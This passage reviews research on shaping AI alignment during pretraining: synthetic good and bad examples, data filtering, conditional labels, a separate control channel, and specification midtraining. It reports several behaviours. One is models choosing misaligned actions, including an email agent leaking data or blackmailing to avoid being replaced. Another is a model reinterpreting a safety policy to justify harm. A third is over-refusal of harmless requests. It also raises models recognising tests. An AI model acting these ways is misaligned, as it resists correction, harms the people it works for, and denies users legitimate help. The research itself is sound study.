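The good examples had by far the largest effect on the base models, and most of that effect survived post-training. One per cent of the data could matter so much if passages in which an AI faces such a choice are rare in ordinary text. For example, if these passages make up 0.1 per cent of the text and the AI misbehaves in 60 per cent of them, adding good examples equal to 1 per cent of the corpus would cut the share in which it misbehaves to about 5 per cent (0.06/1.1).

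The same calculation is wrong for the bad examples. They should have raised the share to 1.06/1.1, or 96 per cent, but the model's rate rose only from 45 to 51 per cent, and not at all on the textbook questions. When Tice and colleagues added bad examples only during midtraining, with about a tenth as many tokens, the rate on article questions reached 67 per cent, so the timing of the documents mattered as well as their number.

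After post-training, the model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining unexpectedly chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model, 21 per cent of the time compared with 34 per cent. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Models trained on the bad examples only late in training chose the misaligned action more often than the ordinary model, 42 or 43 per cent of the time, so exposure alone can't explain the result. The early-exposure model's rate had also dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, although the proportion of bad examples had not changed, and Tice and colleagues couldn't explain why. They trained each model with only one seed, so chance may have affected the results.

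The ordinary base model's misaligned rate of 45 per cent also needs caution, because part of it may reflect confusion about the questions instead of a bad alignment prior. Choosing at random gives a rate of 50 per cent, as does always choosing the first option, because Tice and colleagues presented every question in both orders. The ordinary base model was fairly close to that rate and had the strongest bias towards one position.

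Other training can produce similarly low rates. With the same system prompt, the 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, which were trained without the special documents, chose the misaligned action on 8 and 13 per cent of article questions respectively. Olmo 3 had about ten times as much pretraining text, so this isn't a like-for-like comparison.

A single two-option question can't show what a model would do over a long task with tools, where it would first have to recognise an opportunity to misbehave. The documents also closely matched the article questions. Results were much weaker when Tice and colleagues instead used fiction with admirable AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The researchers suggest that much of each story was about plot and scenery, and that models of this size may have been too small to generalise from everyday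 kindness to high-stakes decisions.

The good examples did not reliably protect the models against emergent misalignment. All four models gave broadly misaligned answers after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Fine-tuning on about 730 million tokens of harmless material, made up of multiple-choice questions and Python code, left misalignment rates roughly unchanged, so Tice and colleagues found no sign in this setting of the elasticity that earlier research had reported.

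### What filtering removes

Tice and colleagues filtered the data with a list of words and phrases. The list flagged any document that mentioned an AI company, a fictional machine such as HAL 9000 or a general term such as "large language models", as well as documents that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". This removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text and 7.9 per cent of the midtraining text. One of the removed midtraining documents was a news report on a public discussion of military ethics that opened with a mine-detecting robot. Tice and colleagues designed the list to miss as little as possible and don't recommend it for commercial training.

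Once the good examples were in the data, filtering added little. After post-training, it lowered the misaligned rate on article questions only from 9.3 to 7.3 per cent. Tice and colleagues note that their good examples often show an AI considering a misaligned action and rejecting it. Filtered text contains little about AIs in that position, so a model trained on it has less relevant knowledge to draw on.

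Filtering makes more sense when the aim is to remove knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out dual-use knowledge, which has both legitimate and harmful applications. According to Castillo and colleagues, this made models more resistant to later fine-tuning meant to undo their safeguards. This is probably because fine-tuning can bring out suppressed knowledge with a few examples, but has to teach missing knowledge from scratch. However, legitimate users lose the knowledge too, and filtering can't stop a model from using a document that someone puts in its prompt.

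*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined filtering with less drastic changes: rewriting unsafe documents as safer ones, adding examples of refusals and moral education, and marking harmful passages with a special token. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested the resulting model, SafeLM, alongside several small models of their own. SafeLM complied with fewer harmful requests, but it refused 33.2 per cent of harmless ones, while their models refused 13.6 to 17.2 per cent. When they gave SafeLM's base model their own post-training, it refused only 17.3 per cent of harmless requests but complied with more harmful ones, so some of SafeLM's apparent safety had come from refusing too much.

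### Labels in the text

SafeLM's special token is a form of conditional pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text given a label. CTRL, a language model from 2019, used labels based on a document's source, such as its web address. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) marked each segment of text as good or bad. After training, the developer supplies the good marker, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed it in training.

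This addresses the mismatch in the earlier example of a myth that appears on 60 per cent of pages. Suppose every page that repeats the myth carries the bad marker and every page that gives the truth carries the good one. The best prediction after the good marker is then the truth, with a loss of zero. The model has also learned the myth, so it can still recognise the myth in a user's question.

The result depends on the accuracy of the labels. If the labels are wrong for one page in ten, true pages marked good make up 0.4 × 0.9 = 36 per cent of all pages, and pages that repeat the myth but are marked good make up 0.6 × 0.1 = 6 per cent. The best predictor then gives the truth a probability of 36/42, or about 86 per cent, after the good marker. More training on the same labels wouldn't improve this.

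According to Castillo and colleagues' summary of the 2023 results, conditioning on preference labels reduced undesirable text, even with prompts designed to provoke it, and preserved performance on other tasks. They see two remaining problems. Developers must choose the labels before training and start again if they later want to control a different quality. The label must also keep its influence when the surrounding text conflicts with it.

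### A channel the text can't change

Castillo and colleagues' model, MANCELLE, addresses both problems with a separate control channel. An encoder network reads a set of control signals, and a decoder network predicts text and can attend to the encoder's output. This attention is one-way, so a sentence in a document can't alter the control signals the encoder has already received. In the mixture equation, the control signal supplies the source f directly, so the model no longer has to infer it from the context.

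To avoid choosing a few labels by hand, Castillo and colleagues took 65,536 features from a sparse autoencoder trained on one of Google's Gemma models. They discarded the features that were unclear, too rare or too common, then grouped the rest by similarity into what they call conditioning units. The larger MANCELLE model, with 3 billion parameters, has 844 of these units.

Training works as follows:

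1. A program divides each document into segments of about 256 tokens.
2. The Gemma model reads each segment and records which units are active in it.
3. The encoder receives a sample of the active units, and usually some inactive ones marked as absent.
4. The decoder predicts the segment from the earlier text and these signals.

The signals therefore contain information about text the decoder hasn't yet seen. Castillo and colleagues use conditional entropy to explain why this makes the model pay attention to them. Let C be the earlier text, Y the next segment and F the signals. The lowest possible loss is H(Y | C) without the signals and H(Y | C, F) with them, where H is the remaining uncertainty about Y. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

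I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

In the example of reference sites and forums, knowing the kind of page lowered the minimum loss on the answer from 0.673 to 0.468 nats. If F identified the kind of page, using it would lower the loss by 0.205 nats. If the earlier text had already made the kind of page obvious, using F would not lower the loss, so training would not push the model to use it.

Castillo and colleagues therefore made the earlier text less informative by replacing the continuation with one from elsewhere at 15 per cent of segment boundaries, so the model had to rely more on the signals. When the finished model generates text, it has no future segment to analyse, so it predicts the signals for the next segment itself. A user can change these predictions with a set of values calculated from examples or with a one-sentence description.

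They tested how strongly the model could bring a given subject into its answers, such as loans and mortgages in a reply about the price of Kobe beef. They then added text to the user's prompt to cancel the effect. In one test, instructions in an ordinary prompt kept 26 per cent of their effect on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 19 per cent on SmolLM3-3B. MANCELLE kept 92 per cent with calculated values and 88 per cent with descriptions.

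Those two models had far more training than MANCELLE but none in resisting such text. Pythia-2.8B, which Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned to follow a steering instruction in its prompt, was a fairer comparison. Before any interference, it brought in the subject more strongly than MANCELLE did. It kept 85 per cent of the effect in the same test but only 69 per cent against an opponent trained by reinforcement learning, which defeated the steering for 21 of 47 subjects. The same kind of opponent defeated MANCELLE on 2 of 37 subjects with calculated values. A smaller version of MANCELLE, with about 400 million parameters, also did better than an ordinary model of similar size trained on the same data, which is the best evidence that the architecture itself helps.

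Inserting a subject is much easier to specify than honesty or good judgement, and the tests don't show that the channel can control either of those. The larger MANCELLE also scored lower on MMLU, at 35.0 per cent, than the fine-tuned Pythia (38.6) and Qwen (57.0). Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap with Pythia to repeating the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. They repeated the tokens because labelling enough text to avoid repetition would have taken about half as much computation as pretraining itself. Someone who can directly change the network's internal values can still weaken the steering.

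### Reasons before examples

A developer can train a model on text that explains its intended behaviour between pretraining and post-training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this with synthetic documents that discuss a specification like those OpenAI and Anthropic have written for their models, followed by ordinary fine-tuning on examples.

In Li and colleagues' simplest experiment, a model learns from conversations in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. These examples fit a taste for affordable things, for American things, or only for particular cheeses, so they leave the model's other preferences underspecified. Li and colleagues wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by a liking for America. They trained one copy of a Llama base model on documents about the first specification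 and another copy on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. The first copy then preferred affordable art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions. The documents had changed the inductive bias with which the model interpreted the examples.

A second experiment, closer to practical use, had the model work as an email agent for a company. The model discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by harmful means such as leaking company data. The rate of misaligned actions fell from 68 to 5 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent for Qwen3-32B, although the fine-tuning examples were all short conversations without tools. Fine-tuning on examples that included written reasoning, without the specification documents, left rates of 48 and 14 per cent.

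The documents totalled only 41 million tokens, so this method uses very little compute compared with pretraining. But its advantage may shrink with more fine-tuning. With up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B took almost no misaligned actions, with or without the documents. The test was then too easy to reveal a difference between the methods.

Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the specification. When it consisted of five rules without reasons, models sometimes reinterpreted a safety policy to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20 per cent of cases. Adding the reasons for each rule reduced the rate to 2 per cent, while adding a similar amount of text as more detailed rules reduced it to 12 per cent. Explaining the rules apparently makes a model less likely to interpret them in unintended ways.

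### A persona from the first token

Minder and colleagues wanted the intended assistant to appear in the training data from the start. Following the persona selection model, they reasoned that post-training would work better if the base model had already learned the right persona. They inserted a short comment into each of about 10 per cent of their pretraining documents, chosen so that half of the tokens came from harmful documents and half from harmless ones. A language model wrote the comments, which discuss the text so far in the first person and in light of a written constitution. A special token before each comment marks the change of speaker, and the same token later introduces the assistant in conversations.

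Minder and colleagues trained their main models, which had 3 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. They included the comments throughout pretraining for one model and only in midtraining for another. Both models trained on exactly the same tokens and had the same post-training, so any consistent difference between them should come from the order of the data.

The early comments affected values more than the late ones did. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the early model chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the late model. At a smaller scale, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gap was about 4 points. The early model also followed the constitution better on the harder questions, by about 14 points at the larger scale and 7 at the smaller. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resisting attempts to obtain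 harmful answers.

These differences depended on post-training connecting the assistant with the persona from pretraining, which Minder and colleagues call persona binding. When they fine-tuned on ordinary answers instead of answers in that persona's style, the advantage on the dilemmas mostly did not appear. In another experiment, they removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited the missing articles 21 per cent as often as it did after full fine-tuning, while a model without the comments never cited them. The assistant therefore used some of what the model had learned in pretraining, even without fine-tuning examples of it.

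The safeguards were still easy to damage. Training on 60,000 chemistry education examples raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, depending on the model. Early comments gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2 per cent for every model, and this takes much less compute than a new pretraining run.

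Tice and colleagues had found less need to start early. They gave one model an extra stage of one billion tokens after midtraining, half of it good examples, and trained another with good examples throughout. After post-training, the first had a misaligned rate of 9.4 per cent on article questions and the second 9.3 per cent. The two studies may differ because Tice's documents closely matched the test, whereas Minder's comments were less similar to the test dilemmas. Both studies used small models, and Minder and colleagues measured values by the probabilities of fixed options because their models often hedged or refused when writing freely.

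### Larger models and agents

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the effect in a larger model. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice's good examples and another on the same amount of bad ones. A third copy was trained on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, without safety training.

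On Tice's questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad examples mostly had similar effects. The model trained on good examples did better on a test of whether it would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, but the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. When the models acted as agents, the three averages did not differ significantly.

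In the conversations, models trained on either kind of document scored at least as well as models trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment may matter more than whether the AI in the text behaves well. It also says such training might make models better at recognising tests, which would improve their scores without improving their behaviour elsewhere.

This is the strongest reason to doubt that the small-model results will carry over, but it isn't decisive. The researchers tested only one set of documents, added late, and say that earlier or different data might work better. Li's documents, which explained a specification, did affect an agent's behaviour in a 32-billion-parameter model. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a follow-up on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reports that chat fine-tuning instilled the intended traits robustly,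 including in situations unlike the training data. The content of the documents and the post-training that follows may therefore matter more than the size of the model.

### The case for a neutral base

Mistakes made during pretraining are expensive to correct. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train. The larger Olmo 3 model used about 46 times as much computation in pretraining, which would cost roughly $1.6 million per attempt at the same price per operation.

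Training on good examples may also make a model less capable. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, it lowered the average score on seven standard tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. When the examples ran throughout pretraining, accuracy on one set of easy science questions fell from 85 to 74 per cent. The team ran too few seeds to tell how much of this was ordinary variation between runs.

A broader objection is that if a base model's makers build one set of values into it, every downstream developer starts from those values, including any mistakes in them. The model may serve thousands of products in different countries, and its makers can't foresee all of them. A novelist, a historian of propaganda and a team building a fraud detection tool all need a model that can represent bad conduct accurately. These varied needs are a reason to give the base model wide knowledge and let each developer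 choose the behaviour later. Castillo and colleagues make a related argument for their control channel, which they designed to be flexible and not to commit in advance to particular values.

But ordinary pretraining isn't neutral either, because it gives the model whatever expectations about AI the web contains. Filtering those out changed the results in Tice's experiments. If developers leave the data alone, those expectations come from people who weren't trying to specify an assistant. The persona in Minder's experiments was also only one of many that the base model had learned, and it had little influence on the dilemmas unless post-training elicited it. A downstream developer with access to that base model could elicit a different one.

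A developer could also keep an ordinary base model and add the intended behaviour to a copy. Tice's extra stage used less than 0.2 per cent as many tokens as the training before it, and Li's documents contained fewer still. Other users could start from the unmodified version, and changing the specification would require repeating only the last stages. But late training may not change values as deeply as early training if the gap that Minder and colleagues found continues to grow with scale. Their largest model had 3 billion parameters, and they describe testing the method on larger ones as the most important next step.
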